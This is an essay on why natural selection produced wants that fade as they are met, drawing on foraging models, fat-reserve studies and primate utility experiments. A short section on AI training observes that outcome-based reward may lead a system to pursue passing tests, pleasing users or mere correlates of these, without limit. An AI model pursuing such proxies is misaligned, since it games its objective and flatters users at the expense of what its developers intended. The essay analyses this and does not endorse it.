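# Why natural selection built satiation into motivation, and whether AI training does the same

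## The terms and the argument from diminishing fitness returns

Satiation is the weakening of an animal's desire for something as it gets more of it. Biologists have studied it mostly in eating and drinking, but people also tire of company, toys and jokes, and it can be hard to decide which of these cases should be grouped together. A common evolutionary explanation is that each additional unit of food, mates or status adds less to an animal's survival and reproduction, so natural selection favoured desires that weaken as they are met. Developers also shape what AI systems pursue, by rewarding results, and it is an open question whether that process contains anything like satiation.

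The essay *Viewing animals as economic agents* gives the example of a cat whose owner never lets the food bowl run empty. The cat eats for a while, goes off to play or nap, and eventually comes back. Why did selection produce a cat that stops eating while food is still available?

That "why" can call for two kinds of explanation. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen’s four questions*, describes a distinction that the biologist Ernst Mayr drew and the ethologist Niko Tinbergen later expanded. A mechanical (or "proximate") explanation describes how a trait works and how it develops in an individual. An evolutionary explanation describes the trait's history and how it affected survival and reproduction. For fever, the mechanical explanation covers the systems that detect an infection and raise body temperature, and the evolutionary explanation covers the advantage of being able to develop a fever.

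Mechanically, the cat stops eating partly because its stomach and intestines send signals about the food they hold to a region of the brainstem. A bodily signal that helps to end a meal, such as stomach stretch or a gut hormone, is called a satiety signal. Researchers are still correcting the details. The preprint *Cellular coding of ingestion in the caudal brainstem* (Ly, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from single brainstem cells in awake animals. When food went straight into the stomach, most cells became steadily more active over many minutes, in step with the total amount of food. When the animals ate the same food by mouth, most cells instead responded briefly, within seconds of contact with it. Even a complete map of these cells would not explain why selection favoured animals that have them.

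### Fitness and its return curve

Fitness is an individual's expected contribution to future generations. The simplest measure is the expected number of surviving offspring, though some models use the growth rate of a type within a population. Both are hard to observe, so researchers who study feeding usually assume, as *Evolution of the control of food intake* states explicitly, that an animal that forages more effectively has more resources for surviving and breeding. Much of the evidence about fitness is therefore indirect.

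The fitness return curve gives an animal's expected fitness for each amount of a good that it has. The economists Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, use a version of it, a function from the rates at which an individual obtains various foods to the rate at which it produces offspring. They assume that the function rises with every good. The argument about satiation depends on how fast it rises, which this assumption leaves open. The slope of the curve is the marginal return, the extra fitness from one more unit. A hungry bird may gain a good deal of fitness from a second berry but hardly any from an eleventh.

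Some invented numbers make the point easier to see.

| Meals per day | Expected surviving offspring | Marginal return of the last meal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 0 |

This animal has a fitness ceiling at four meals, beyond which more food adds no fitness. (Real curves can also turn down. Too much water harms an animal and can kill it.) Suppose the time, energy and exposure to predators involved in getting each meal reduce the animal's fitness by the equivalent of 0.2 offspring. The animal then does best to stop after three meals, because a fourth would add 0.1 offspring but take away 0.2.

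In symbols, if W(x) is fitness with amount x of the good, the animal should stop where the slope W′(x) falls to c, the fitness cost of the next unit. For example, if W(x) = ln(1 + x), the slope is 1/(1 + x), which keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. If more of the good cost nothing, the animal would always gain by taking it. With a cost of 0.1 per unit, it should stop at nine units. Diminishing returns alone therefore justify only a weaker want, and stopping altogether makes sense only if there is also a ceiling or a cost.

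Part of the cost is opportunity cost, the value of the best thing the animal could be doing instead. *Spatial Heterogeneity in the Strength of Plant-Herbivore Interactions under Predation Risk*, a study of bison, gives the examples of defending a territory, breeding, and feeding elsewhere. Where good food is plentiful, an animal that stays in a poor patch gives up more, so it should be choosier and move on sooner. White-tailed deer and Angora goats do become more selective when their habitat improves.

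The amount x is what the animal has *now*. Bodies burn food and lose water, so an animal on the flat part of its curve returns to the steep part within hours or days, which is why the cat goes back to the bowl.

### Satiation and its lookalikes

Satiation is a drop in an animal's desire for a good as it gets more of it, and the desire returns when the good runs low. Feeding researchers distinguish satiation from satiety. *The Phantom Satiation Hypothesis of Bariatric Surgery* uses "satiation" for what ends a meal and "satiety" for the lack of hunger between meals. This distinction matters little for the evolutionary argument, because both are a loss of desire that lasts until the body needs more.

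The definition is about wanting, which an observer has to infer, for example from choices. In *Worth the work?*, two monkeys chose between 0.2 and 0.25 millilitres of juice for the same effort. Early in a session, when a monkey was thirsty, it strongly preferred the larger amount. Later it took the smaller amount more often, and the estimated value of the juice fell as the monkey drank. Satiation should produce this pattern, but boredom with juice would produce roughly the same one, and behaviour alone often can't distinguish between such explanations.

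Habituation is a fading response to a repeated stimulus, whether or not any need has been met. Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, found that animals working to switch on a light slow down sharply within a session, even though they consume nothing that could fill a bodily store. With food or water, either filling up or habituation could explain the slowdown, and recovery after a break cannot distinguish them because habituated responses also recover. Lloyd and colleagues suggest two better tests, which are to change the reward slightly, say by offering a different food, or to introduce something new and unrelated, such as a sound. If the animal starts working again, habituation was at least part of the cause, because a sound does not change what is in the stomach. People eat more in front of a television, which Lloyd and colleagues interpret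 as the same effect. They also doubt that filling up explains most of the slowdown that experimenters see within a session. Sensory-specific satiety, a borderline case with a misleading name, is the drop in the pleasantness of a food someone has been eating relative to foods they have not. Wilkinson and Brunstrom (2016), in *Sensory specific satiety*, say the prevailing view is that habituation governs it.

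A meal can also end because nothing more will fit, but people usually stop wanting food well before that point. Healthy young men asked to eat pizza until they cannot manage another bite eat about twice as much as when they stop at comfortably full. In *Meal Enjoyment and Tolerance in Women and Men*, participants scored how much they wanted each serving as it arrived. The scores began positive, fell steadily, and were below zero by the serving that filled them up (−3.8 for women and −4.1 for men). If capacity alone had ended the meal, wanting should have stayed high until the last mouthful. The two causes are hard to separate fully, since a stretched stomach is both a sign that the limit is near and one of the signals that lower wanting. The distinction is clearer in thirsty animals with a surgical opening that drains out the water they swallow. According to *The Neurocircuitry of fluid satiation*,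 they drink far more than they need, and many continue until they appear fatigued. Those animals stop because they are worn out, apparently while still thirsty.

An animal may also stop eating because something else has become more pressing. *Signals of energy availability in sleep* limits satiation to a loss of desire that comes from physiological signals, which excludes breaking off a meal to escape a predator. Ecologists measure this sort of departure by the "giving-up density", the amount of food an animal leaves behind in a patch. *Converting Predation Cues into Conservation Tools*, a study of mice, explains that a forager should leave once the harvest is worth less than the energy, danger and missed opportunities combined. A mouse that abandons seeds because an owl is about may be just as hungry as before, and should come back when the owl has gone. Sea slugs have a more rigid response.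 In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett (2018) describes how a hormone released during laying shuts down feeding, whatever the state of the slug's reserves, and so keeps the slugs from eating their own eggs.

Switching and satiation both follow from marginal returns, but the want itself gets weaker only in satiation. The cat in its patch of sun could be showing either or both.

### The argument in three premises

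With those terms the common explanation runs as follows.

1. Beyond some amount, more of a good adds less fitness. (Against this would count a good whose every further unit adds as much as the one before, or more.)
2. Selection shapes wants so that their strength follows the marginal return. (Against this would count wants that stay strong where the return has long been flat, or that fade where it is still steep.)
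3. A signal that tracks the animal's state is available and cheap. (Against this would count a need that no affordable signal can follow.)

So wants satiate.

Premise 1 seems nearly obvious for food, which may be why theorists often assume it in their models. *The evolution and devolution of cognitive control* simulates the evolution of simple agents that find and eat food. Eating raises an agent's energy most when its energy is low and less as it climbs, and energy directly sets how much the agent reproduces. This is a fair way to model eating, but a simulation that assumes diminishing returns can't be evidence for them, and it gives no reason to expect diminishing returns from mates or rank.

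The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Robson and Robalino treat wants as a way for selection to delegate choices to individuals who know their local conditions. Spurrett similarly argues that an animal's rankings of its options help it act efficiently if they respond to its changing needs. For example, an animal should value actions that lead to water more as it becomes dehydrated. But Spurrett claims only that such rankings are one workable way to decide what to do next, which is weaker than premise 2 requires.

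Higginson, McNamara and Houston (2016), in *Fatness and fitness*, modelled an animal that minimises its risk of dying from starvation or predation by moving between a safe activity and a dangerous one that brings in more energy. If moving between them adds no danger, the best policy is to take the risk when reserves are below a certain threshold, which depends on the environment, and play safe when they are above it. This supports premise 2. But they also found that selection against storing more than the best amount is usually weak, and they suggest that immediate rewards could easily override whatever holds an animal back. Premise 2 may therefore be right about the direction of selection, even if the resulting restraint is fairly weak.

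The usual argument also rests on the unstated assumption that ancestors reached the flat part of the fitness curve often enough for selection to adjust the want to it. If an animal's ancestors never had too much of something, there is no particular reason to expect the animal to be good at stopping.

Jellyfish provide some support for premise 3. In *Satiety differentially modulates feeding steps in the jellyfish Cladonema*, the experimenters fed jellyfish for five minutes, cut off tentacles at various times afterwards and tested them in isolation. The reflex that contracts a tentacle was already suppressed in tentacles removed five minutes after the meal, so a signal had reached them quickly, even though jellyfish have no centralised brain. A change in how the tentacles paralysed prey took about an hour to appear. If an animal this simple can signal that it has eaten, a crude signal can't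 require many resources.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny has argued that signals inside the body tend to be reliable because the parts of an animal share the same interests. Spurrett thinks this is too optimistic. Artificial sweeteners set off receptors whose job is to detect digestible sugar, and some needs may involve quantities that the body can't track reliably without using many resources. Human fullness seems to be an unreliable signal of energy intake. *Are gastrointestinal signals the principal guides to human appetite and energy balance?* describes an eleven-week study in which volunteers ate meals that differed only in fat content, and therefore in energy. Both groups ate about the same weight of food each day, 1,400 to 1,450 grams, and their body weights drifted apart. This suggests that fullness followed the bulk of the food more closely than its energy. Such a signal can still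 satiate a want, but at the wrong amount when the food changes.

### The same question about training

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a scoring rule turns what happened into a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes actions that led to high reward more likely. Developers of large AI models use it with outcome-based rewards, which depend on the result of an attempt, such as whether a piece of software passes its tests, and not on how the model reached that result.

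Put reward in the place of fitness, and the system's pursuits in the place of an animal's wants, and the argument becomes:

1. Beyond some amount, more of what the system achieves or acquires earns less additional reward.
2. Training shapes the system's pursuits so that their strength follows the marginal reward.
3. The system can register cheaply how much it already has.

If all of that held, a trained system's pursuits should satiate too. In one respect, it is easier to find out whether the reward flattens for a trained system than for an animal, because people write the scoring rule and can put a ceiling in it, though where they put it matters a great deal.

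It is harder to infer what a system will pursue from the reward it receives. A cat wants food, not surviving offspring, and natural selection linked the two. *Viewing animals as economic agents* complicates this a little by describing dopamine, a signalling chemical in the brain, as something animals can never get enough of, unlike food and water. A reader's comment beneath the essay objects that dopamine mainly marks the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got. On that view, the animal wants the water, and the dopamine changes what it will do next time. Reward in reinforcement learning is primarily a training signal of that sort, so a system may come to pursue passing tests, pleasing its users, or something that merely tended to go along with these. Even where the reward levels off, the system's desire for any of these things need not.

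A fifth meal is past the ceiling and adds nothing, but eating it is a mistake only because it subtracts 0.2. So in training where extra effort has no downside for the system, a reward that stops rising removes the incentive to continue but doesn't create one to stop.

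## Why selection would tie the strength of a want to its marginal return

Premise 2, that selection matches the strength of a want to its marginal return, still needs a reason. Only reproduction counts in natural selection, so it isn't obvious why animals should want food for its own sake. An animal could in principle want only offspring, and eat because eating helps it have them. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, start from this puzzle and point out that people readily give up expected offspring for other things. For example, fertility fell as incomes rose in modern times.

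Economists have supplied most of the theory here, drawing on the "principal-agent problem", in which one party (the principal) depends on the choices of another (the agent), who knows things the principal doesn't. In the standard case, a firm's manager knows how the business runs from day to day, while the owner sees little more than the profits. The owner therefore designs a contract that gives the manager a reason to want high profits too. The game theorist Kenneth Binmore suggested in 1994 that natural selection and the individual are related in a similar way, and Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, developed the idea. When Robson writes of what "Nature wishes", he means only that the types of individual that reproduce fastest come to dominate the population.

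An individual's inherited wants and its own perceptions provide different information. A hunter can see where the prey is today and how strong it looks, which no inherited instruction could have covered, but he can't see the long-run effects of his diet. Over many generations, fatty food gave primates energy and sunlight helped them make vitamin D, so individuals who happened to like both left more descendants. Someone who inherits those likings benefits from those ancestors' experience without knowing about it.

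### Why not simply want offspring?

In economics, a utility function gives each of an individual's options a number, with higher numbers for the options it prefers. Rayo and Robson ask which utility function would lead an individual to the choices that are best for its fitness. One possibility is an automaton that gets a utility of 1 for the correct action in each situation and 0 for anything else. This would work, but the list of situations would be immense, and they suspect that an animal able to work things out for itself is more efficient.

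Caring only about offspring would also work if an individual knew everything that its ancestors' history had established, but no individual does. Nobody starts life knowing that the compatibility of two parents' immune systems affects their children, for instance. Instead, people seem to like the smell of compatible partners.

An individual that learned what is good for it by counting its own offspring would often get it wrong, as a small example from Robson and Robalino shows. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, for an average of 5/3. Option B has the odds reversed and averages 4/3. The individual doesn't know this, so it tries each option once, commits to whichever produced more, and tosses a coin if they tied. A produces more with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The two tie with probability 4/9, and the coin picks A in half of those cases. The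 individual therefore commits to A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3, and wrongly to B with probability 1/3.

After committing, these learners average 14/9 offspring, or about 1.56, while individuals with an inborn preference for A average 1.67. With that advantage of about 7% per generation, the inborn type would double its numbers relative to the learners in ten generations. More trials would reduce the mistakes, but individuals have too few offspring for that. In a stable population without sex, each individual has one surviving offspring on average.

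Robson compares wants to the scores inside a chess program. Only winning matters in chess, but the program can't look far enough ahead to see who will win, so it adds up points for pieces and position. The point values come from a large number of completed games. A want for food likewise assigns a value now to something whose effect on reproduction may come much later.

Robson and Robalino also show how the division of labour might work for a varied diet. Their individual splits its time among several foods, each of which it can look for in several places. If the chances of finding each food had stayed the same for long enough, selection could have fixed the whole routine. If they change too quickly for that, selection can still achieve the best possible result by making the individual's utility identical to the function that relates its diet to its number of offspring, and leaving the individual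 to choose where to look and for how long.

### From expected offspring to diminishing marginal utility

This identity between utility and fitness can be derived for a simple case. Suppose a large population reproduces asexually, and each individual's number of offspring is an independent random draw with average m. Good and bad luck cancel out across the population, so it multiplies by m each generation. A type with a higher average will therefore outnumber a type with a lower one in the long run, however widely individual results vary.

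Let f(r), the fitness return curve, be the expected number of offspring of an individual with resources r. If the individual can't be sure what resources it will get, its type grows by the average of f(r) over the possible outcomes, written E[f(r)]. The type that chooses among uncertain prospects to maximise E[f(r)] outgrows all the others. Economists call this maximising expected utility, with f as the utility function. If f flattens as resources increase, each further unit adds less utility than the one before, which is diminishing marginal utility.

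Suppose, using the invented numbers from the earlier table, that an animal can have three meals for certain or toss a coin for either one meal or five. Both options average three meals, but the certain one gives 3.5 offspring and the coin toss gives an average of (2.0 + 3.6)/2 = 2.8. Selection would favour animals that turn down the gamble because the fifth meal is worth so much less to them than the second. In this theory, caution about gambles and a fading want both come from the diminishing return on each extra meal.

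If the amount of food were always certain, getting it took no effort, and the animal had nothing else to do, any utility function that rose with food, even a straight line, would lead to the same choices as f. So the derivation gives a reason for selection to favor the flattening only where there are risks or competing goods, which is probably most of an animal's life.

It also assumes that risks are independent across individuals, which isn't true of a drought that hits everyone at once. Suppose each individual of some type has four offspring in a good generation and one in a bad generation, with equal probability. If luck is independent, the type multiplies by 2.5 every generation. If everyone shares the same luck, the type multiplies by 4 in some generations and by 1 in others, which works out at a factor of 2 per generation in the long run. When risk is shared, selection maximises the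 average logarithm of f, which flattens even where f is a straight line. Shared risk therefore gives selection an additional reason to favour wants that fade. Theorists disagree somewhat about how general this is. Robatto and Szentes found in 2013 that the difference between shared and independent risk disappears if births and deaths happen continuously at rates that don't depend on age, and Robson and Samuelson found in 2019 that it generally comes back when the rates do depend on age.

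Shared risk can even mean that there is no single best point at which to stop. Robson describes a model, based on work by Theodore Bergstrom, of squirrels gathering nuts for winter. A squirrel that gathers enough for a long winter has a 1/2 chance of surviving the autumn, and a squirrel that gathers only enough for a short winter has a 3/4 chance. If every squirrel of a type gathers the small amount, the type dies out in the first long winter, however rare long winters are. If they all gather the large amount, the type loses half its members every autumn. The type that does best has members that choose at random. When one winter in ten is long, three tenths of them should gather for a long winter and the rest should stop early. Two of these squirrels can therefore stop at very different amounts while both follow the best available rule.

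### Ten hours to divide

In the next example, an animal has ten hours to divide between feeding and searching for mates. Feeding for h hours adds 4√h to its fitness, in arbitrary units, so each further hour adds less than the one before. Each hour of searching for mates adds 1.

| Hours feeding | Fitness from feeding | Gain from the last hour of feeding | Fitness from mate search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
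| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 9 | 13.00 |
| 4 | 8.00 | 1.07 | 6 | 14.00 |
| 5 | 8.94 | 0.94 | 5 | 13.94 |
| 7 | 10.58 | 0.79 | 3 | 13.58 |
| 10 | 12.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 12.65 |

The slope of 4√h is 2/√h, which falls to 1, the value of an hour's search, when h is 4. The best plan is therefore to feed for four hours and search for six. A fifth hour of feeding would add 0.94 but lose the 1 that an hour of search would bring. An animal whose wants followed these returns would stop feeding while it still wanted food, because by then its want to search would be slightly stronger.

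How long the animal should feed depends on what an hour of searching for a mate is worth. If an hour's search were worth 2, the animal should feed for one hour. If it were worth 0.5, the animal should feed all day, since even the tenth hour of feeding adds 0.65. The animal should divide its day only because the returns to feeding diminish. If feeding added a constant 1.2 an hour, it should feed for all ten hours.

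In the table, feeding for five hours loses 0.06, less than half a percent of the total, while feeding all day loses almost 10%. Selection would therefore act strongly against an animal that never stopped and only weakly against one that stopped a bit late. Higginson and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about fat reserves.

Foraging theory has a result of the same form, which Robson uses to argue that utility could have come from problems like this one. Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem (1976) concerns an animal that feeds in a series of patches and loses time travelling between them. To get the most energy per hour overall, it should leave each patch when its rate of energy gain there drops to the best average rate it could achieve across the whole environment. Critics object that an animal can't know this average, but in 1985 John McNamara and Alasdair Houston described a simple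 rule of thumb by which it can learn the rate as it forages. Real animals can also do well on problems of this kind. In a 1978 experiment, great tits choosing between two feeding options with unknown odds gave up some food early on to find out which was better, and they came within 5% of the highest payoff theoretically possible.

### A monkey's curve for juice

The shape of a want is hard to measure directly, but Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, did it for juice in two rhesus monkeys. A monkey chose between a certain amount of juice and a gamble that gave either a smaller or a larger amount with equal probability. The experimenters adjusted the certain amount until the monkey had no preference. On one day, a gamble between 0.1 and 1.2 millilitres was worth the same as a certain 0.76. If 0.1 millilitres has a utility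 of 0 and 1.2 has a utility of 1, then 0.76 has a utility of 0.5. They then used 0.76 as an outcome in new gambles to find the amounts with utilities of 0.25 and 0.75, and continued until they had enough points to draw a curve.

Both monkeys had S-shaped curves. The curve bent upwards for small amounts, and the monkeys valued a gamble between 0.1 and 0.4 millilitres at more than its average of 0.25. It then ran straight before flattening at larger amounts, where they valued a gamble between 0.9 and 1.2 millilitres at less than its average of 1.05. The curves also predicted how the monkeys would value twelve gambles that the experimenters had not used to draw the curves.

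Stauffer and colleagues recorded from 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys received gambles without having to choose. In each of three gambles, low, middle and high, the larger outcome was 0.15 millilitres above the average. The cells' response to that outcome was about twice as large in the middle gamble, where the utility curve is steepest, so they seemed to follow the slope of the curve, which is marginal utility, rather than the amount of extra juice. Across the whole population, responses to the smaller outcomes did not reliably follow the slope, possibly because dopamine cells fire slowly to begin with and can't slow down much further.

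A signal like this could teach an animal what to want. When Stauffer and colleagues fed the recorded responses into a simple learning model, the model learned to assign a higher value to a gamble between 0.1 and 1.2 millilitres than to one between 0.5 and 0.8, although both average 0.65. The monkeys had the same preference. Stauffer and colleagues note that this doesn't show that the curve originates in dopamine cells. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* argues more generally that a reward's value depends on what it does for the animal, so a useful brain signal should follow subjective value rather than physical amount.

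How much does this help premise 2? The brain does appear to contain something like marginal utility, and at larger amounts it declines. But at small amounts each extra drop was worth more than the last, which a curve that flattens from the beginning doesn't predict. The experiment also concerned the size of a single serving, and the monkeys' choices did not detectably depend on how much juice they had already earned that day, so the flattening isn't satiation. (The monkeys in *Worth the work?* did become less keen on juice as they drank.)

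The amounts at stake were also tiny. A 13-kilogram monkey drinks far more than a millilitre in a day, so the fitness return curve ought to be practically straight over that range. A monkey whose utility copied that curve would value each gamble at almost exactly its average. The bends that Stauffer and colleagues found probably have some other main cause. One candidate, which Robson and Robalino discuss, is that brains perceive amounts imprecisely and do best to be most sensitive in the range where most of their choices fall.

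### How closely do wants have to follow returns?

Rayo and Robson show that utility shouldn't always equal fitness. When an individual can act only on its own information, the best utility function is fitness plus an extra term that reflects what ancestral experience established. In their words, the marginal utility of an action "does not depend only on its fitness value".

One of Rayo and Robson's examples is about effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ancestral experience suggests a payoff of 4 per unit of effort, the individual's own observation suggests 2, and the best estimate weights them equally, giving 3. Suppose also that x units of effort cost x²/2, so the marginal cost is x. The best choice is then 3 units. An individual that wanted only offspring and relied on its own observation would stop at 2. A utility function equal to its fitness plus 4x − x²/2 gets it to 3. Between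 2 and 3 units, the individual wants to go on even though, as far as it can tell, more effort is reducing its fitness.

This looks like a counterexample to premise 2, but I think it mostly clarifies what the premise should say.

The individual's want at effort x has strength 6 − 2x, which is exactly twice 3 − x, the marginal return estimated from ancestral and local evidence together. So the want does follow the marginal return when it is estimated this way, but not the marginal return as the individual sees it.

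The general result is looser than this example. Rayo and Robson require only that the utility function lead to the best choice, since selection would not have favored anything more. That fixes the point at which a want should give way to other things, but the strength of the want can vary fairly freely elsewhere. The ancestral part can also go out of date. If the payoff for effort has dropped to 2 for good, the individual will still make 3 units of effort and end up with a fitness of 1.5, when it could have had 2 by stopping earlier.

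Vromen makes a more basic criticism in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*. He thinks Robson assumes the existence of wants instead of explaining it. In one of Robson's models, an individual tries two options in turn, keeps a running total of the difference in utility between them, and commits to the better one when the total is large enough. Vromen objects that this requires a good memory and that the individual already has utilities to add up. A simpler creature might stay with an option after a satisfying result and switch after a disappointing one, and it could keep switching forever. He also sees no evidence that human ancestors faced choices like this or competed with the automata Robson compares them to.

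Robson also argues that storing utilities takes less storage than storing a verdict for every pair of options. With 100 options, an animal would need to store 100 utilities or 4,950 verdicts. Vromen replies that automatic behaviour needn't work by comparing pairs, and that Robson ignores the effort of comparing utilities each time the animal chooses.

Vromen prefers an alternative from evolutionary psychology, in which people have many specialised mechanisms that each start under their own conditions. These mechanisms produce and change desires, so desires aren't fixed inputs to a general calculation. This would be a serious problem for an economist who needs stable preferences, but much less of one for an explanation of satiation. A thirst mechanism that starts when the body is short of water and stops when it isn't would produce a want that fades and returns.

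A set of separate mechanisms may not balance wants finely. Suppose the animal with ten hours has a fixed rule to feed for four and then search for mates. That's ideal when an hour's search is worth 1. If mates become more plentiful and an hour's search is worth 2, the rule gives a total of 20, whereas an animal that compared the returns would feed for one hour and get 22. A specialised mechanism could include a condition for plentiful mates, so the disagreement is partly about how many such conditions real animals have. Robson and Robalino cite research suggesting that pleasures as different as food and music activate similar brain circuits, which would make comparison easier, though they describe the evidence about felt pleasure as less complete. Vromen allows that Robson's conclusions may be right even if the arguments for them are poor.

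Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, accepts that fitness and utility often rank options in the same order, because animals that prefer what is good for them tend to do it, and if the preference is heritable it should spread. He notes an exception in cultural species such as humans, where a preference for whatever is popular or entertaining can spread even if it reduces fitness. But he denies that fitness and utility play the same role in their respective theories.

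One of his reasons bears on whether a want can be said to weaken. In standard economic theory, utility numbers only have meaning relative to one set of preferences. If someone who wanted a new car comes to prefer keeping her old one, the theory gives no way to tell whether keeping it satisfies her more now than the new car would have before, because the two sets of numbers have no common scale. So it might seem meaningless to say that food has less utility for a full animal than for a hungry one.

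There are at least two ways around this. Hunger can be an input to a single, unchanging utility function, just as how hot or cold someone is affects whether they find a cold drink pleasant. Or an observer can measure the want by what the animal will give up to satisfy it, such as the effort it will make for a mouthful of food, as long as the same effort is as burdensome to the animal as before. Schulz himself allows that a physiological quantity, such as the strength of an expected reward, might sometimes supply the common scale.

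Schulz's other reason is that an agent in economic theory compares all its options and takes the best, while selection improves a trait by small steps from its current state and can get stuck on a minor peak when there is a higher one elsewhere. The animal with ten hours has only one peak, at four hours of feeding, and small steps would lead there from either side. But the step from five hours down to four is worth less than half a percent, and in a small enough population chance could easily outweigh an advantage of that size.

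## Why animals stop eating while food remains

The animal with ten hours to divide lost very little by feeding an hour too long, but that result came from an invented curve. What shape is the curve for real food, and why does it bend?

An animal that has eaten enough for today can still benefit from eating more, because it can store the surplus as fat. Speakman and Elmquist (2022), in *Obesity*, compare fat to a sea wall, where each extra metre of height prevents fewer floods because bigger waves are rarer. Similarly, a little fat covers the short gaps in feeding that happen all the time, and more fat helps only in longer, less common gaps. Among Hadza hunter-gatherers, men carry enough fat to survive about three weeks without food and women about six weeks, which is probably long enough to outlast most illnesses.

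Diminishing returns alone don't give an animal a reason to stop eating, so extra fat must also do some harm. Speakman and Elmquist note that fat takes energy to carry, and that it comes with some lean tissue that burns energy even at rest. A heavier animal may be slower to escape a predator, or have to spend longer feeding in the open. Fitness should therefore rise steeply with fat reserves at first, then flatten, and eventually fall.

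### A forager with one threshold

The model by Higginson and colleagues that supported premise 2 includes these dangers. In each small time step, the animal burns some energy, more if it is heavier, and starves if its reserves reach zero. In the simplest version, it can either rest in a refuge, where there is no food and there are no predators, or forage, with a 40% chance of finding food and a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting a predator in each step. Predators are three times as likely to kill an animal with full reserves as one with none. Higginson and colleagues calculated which option at each level of reserves would give the lowest long-run death rate.

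The best policy is a single threshold, which is 19 units of energy with the standard settings. The animal should forage at or below that level and rest above it.

The threshold depends on how the two death rates change as reserves increase. An animal starves when it fails to find food for too many steps in a row. If it has a 40% chance of finding food at each step, the chance of finding none for ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, and for fifteen steps it is about 0.05%. Each additional five steps' worth of reserves makes a fatal run about thirteen times less likely, so the first few units of fat save many more lives than later ones. Deaths from predators, however, increase slowly and steadily with weight. The animal should stop eating where one more unit of reserves would add as many deaths from predators as it prevents from starvation, which is the rule W′(x) = c from earlier, with deaths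 in place of offspring.

An animal's risk of starvation drops quickly as its reserves grow. The benefit of eating more therefore balances the added danger from predators only once starvation has become rare. Most animals in the model die from predators, yet the risk of starvation has a large effect on the level of reserves at which they should stop eating. If food never ran short, the best policy would be to carry just enough reserves to stay alive.

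If foraging were perfectly safe, the threshold for stopping would be very high. As foraging gets more dangerous, the threshold drops and the animal accepts a greater risk of starving. More plentiful food can raise or lower it, depending on the details of the supply. An animal with a fixed threshold would therefore do worse than one that adjusted to its surroundings.

If moving between the refuge and the food is itself dangerous, an animal should keep foraging until its reserves reach an upper threshold, then rest until they fall to a lower one. With a single threshold, it would go back and forth too often. Two animals with the same reserves could therefore both be behaving optimally while one feeds and the other rests. This is one reason an observer can't tell how much an animal needs food just by seeing whether it is eating.

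The best point to stop eating changes again when food is suddenly abundant. In *Costs of Foraging Predispose Animals to Obesity-Related Mortality*, McNamara, Houston and Higginson (2015) considered rare, short gluts in which an animal can fatten quickly with little danger. The extra fat lets the animal stay in its refuge afterwards, but too much makes it ill. They proved that the animal should eat until its risk of dying while resting at its new weight equals its overall risk of dying in normal times.

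For example, suppose that 5 in 1,000 animals die each month under normal conditions, but only 1 in 1,000 would die while resting with moderate extra fat. A longer rest is then safer than returning to normal life, so the animal should eat more. It should stop once it is so fat that the death rate while resting also reaches 5 in 1,000. More predators should therefore make animals leaner in ordinary times but fatter after a glut, because a long rest is worth more when normal life is more dangerous. If an animal eats well past its usual level during a brief glut, its satiation may be working normally.

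### Little harm in overshooting

Higginson and colleagues also found that survival dropped quickly when an animal's threshold was too low but only slowly when it was too high. This pattern appeared in every version of their model, including ones with long famines and ones where the danger from predators rose steeply with weight.

This is why they expect immediate rewards to override an animal's restraint so easily. They add that mutations that weaken the restraint do little harm and so could persist.

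Selection should therefore make animals much more reluctant to stop eating too early than too late, with hunger a strong motive and fullness a fairly weak one. If an animal senses its own reserves imprecisely, it should aim for slightly more than the best level, because having too much does less harm than having too little. An animal that regularly eats a bit past that level could then be well adapted, which makes premise 2 harder to test.

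Weak selection can have large effects given enough time. Speakman (2018), in *The evolution of body fatness*, calculates that a gene variant with an advantage of just 0.5% in each famine could spread from a single individual to the entire population after about 6,000 famines. That would take about 900,000 years if famines come once every 150 years, but predators are a danger every day. How much a flat curve matters therefore depends on how often selection happens and, as with the animal dividing its ten hours, on population size.

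*Shrinking body size under climate warming*, a field study of barn swallows from 1993 to 2023, gives some idea of how strong the selection is. None of the body measurements predicted whether a bird would survive the year, except that lighter males survived better than heavier ones. This is roughly what we would expect if survival changed little with body size.

*Rapid adaptive phenotypic change following colonization of a newly restored habitat* describes much stronger selection in a recently founded bird population in Malta. The birds that researchers recaptured were close to the best body mass for the island, and those they never recaptured were well above it. By the paper's estimate, 1% more mass went with about 0.4% lower fitness. But these birds had started out too heavy for their new home, and fitness can fall steeply far from the best mass even if it barely changes near it. Both studies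 measured body mass, which includes muscle and bone, so they are only indirect evidence about fat.

### What is the fat for?

In Higginson and colleagues' model, animals carry fat because they might have bad luck finding food. If that's right, they should carry more when food is unpredictable. This is called the insurance hypothesis, and *Food insecurity as a cause of adiposity* (Bateson and Pepper, 2023) reviews the evidence for it.

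Much of the best evidence comes from starlings. In one experiment, birds had unlimited food except for a randomly chosen five hours on five days of each week. By week 19 they were about 2.7% heavier than birds that always had food, though they had eaten slightly less in total. Four other experiments interrupted the birds' access to food within each day, sometimes by removing it for 12 of 20 twenty-minute periods, chosen at random. The starlings gained about 3% in weight within a week while eating about 13% less.

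The birds with interrupted food gained weight while eating less. Their droppings contained about 1% less energy, which suggests that they absorbed slightly more from their food, but not enough to make up for eating less. In one of the experiments they also spent more time roosting. Bateson and Pepper infer that the birds must have burned less energy, perhaps by using less to maintain their bodies. In the 19-week experiment, the birds with interrupted food regrew their feathers more slowly. So an animal can raise its reserves without eating more overall, and a change in weight isn't a reliable measure of a change in appetite.

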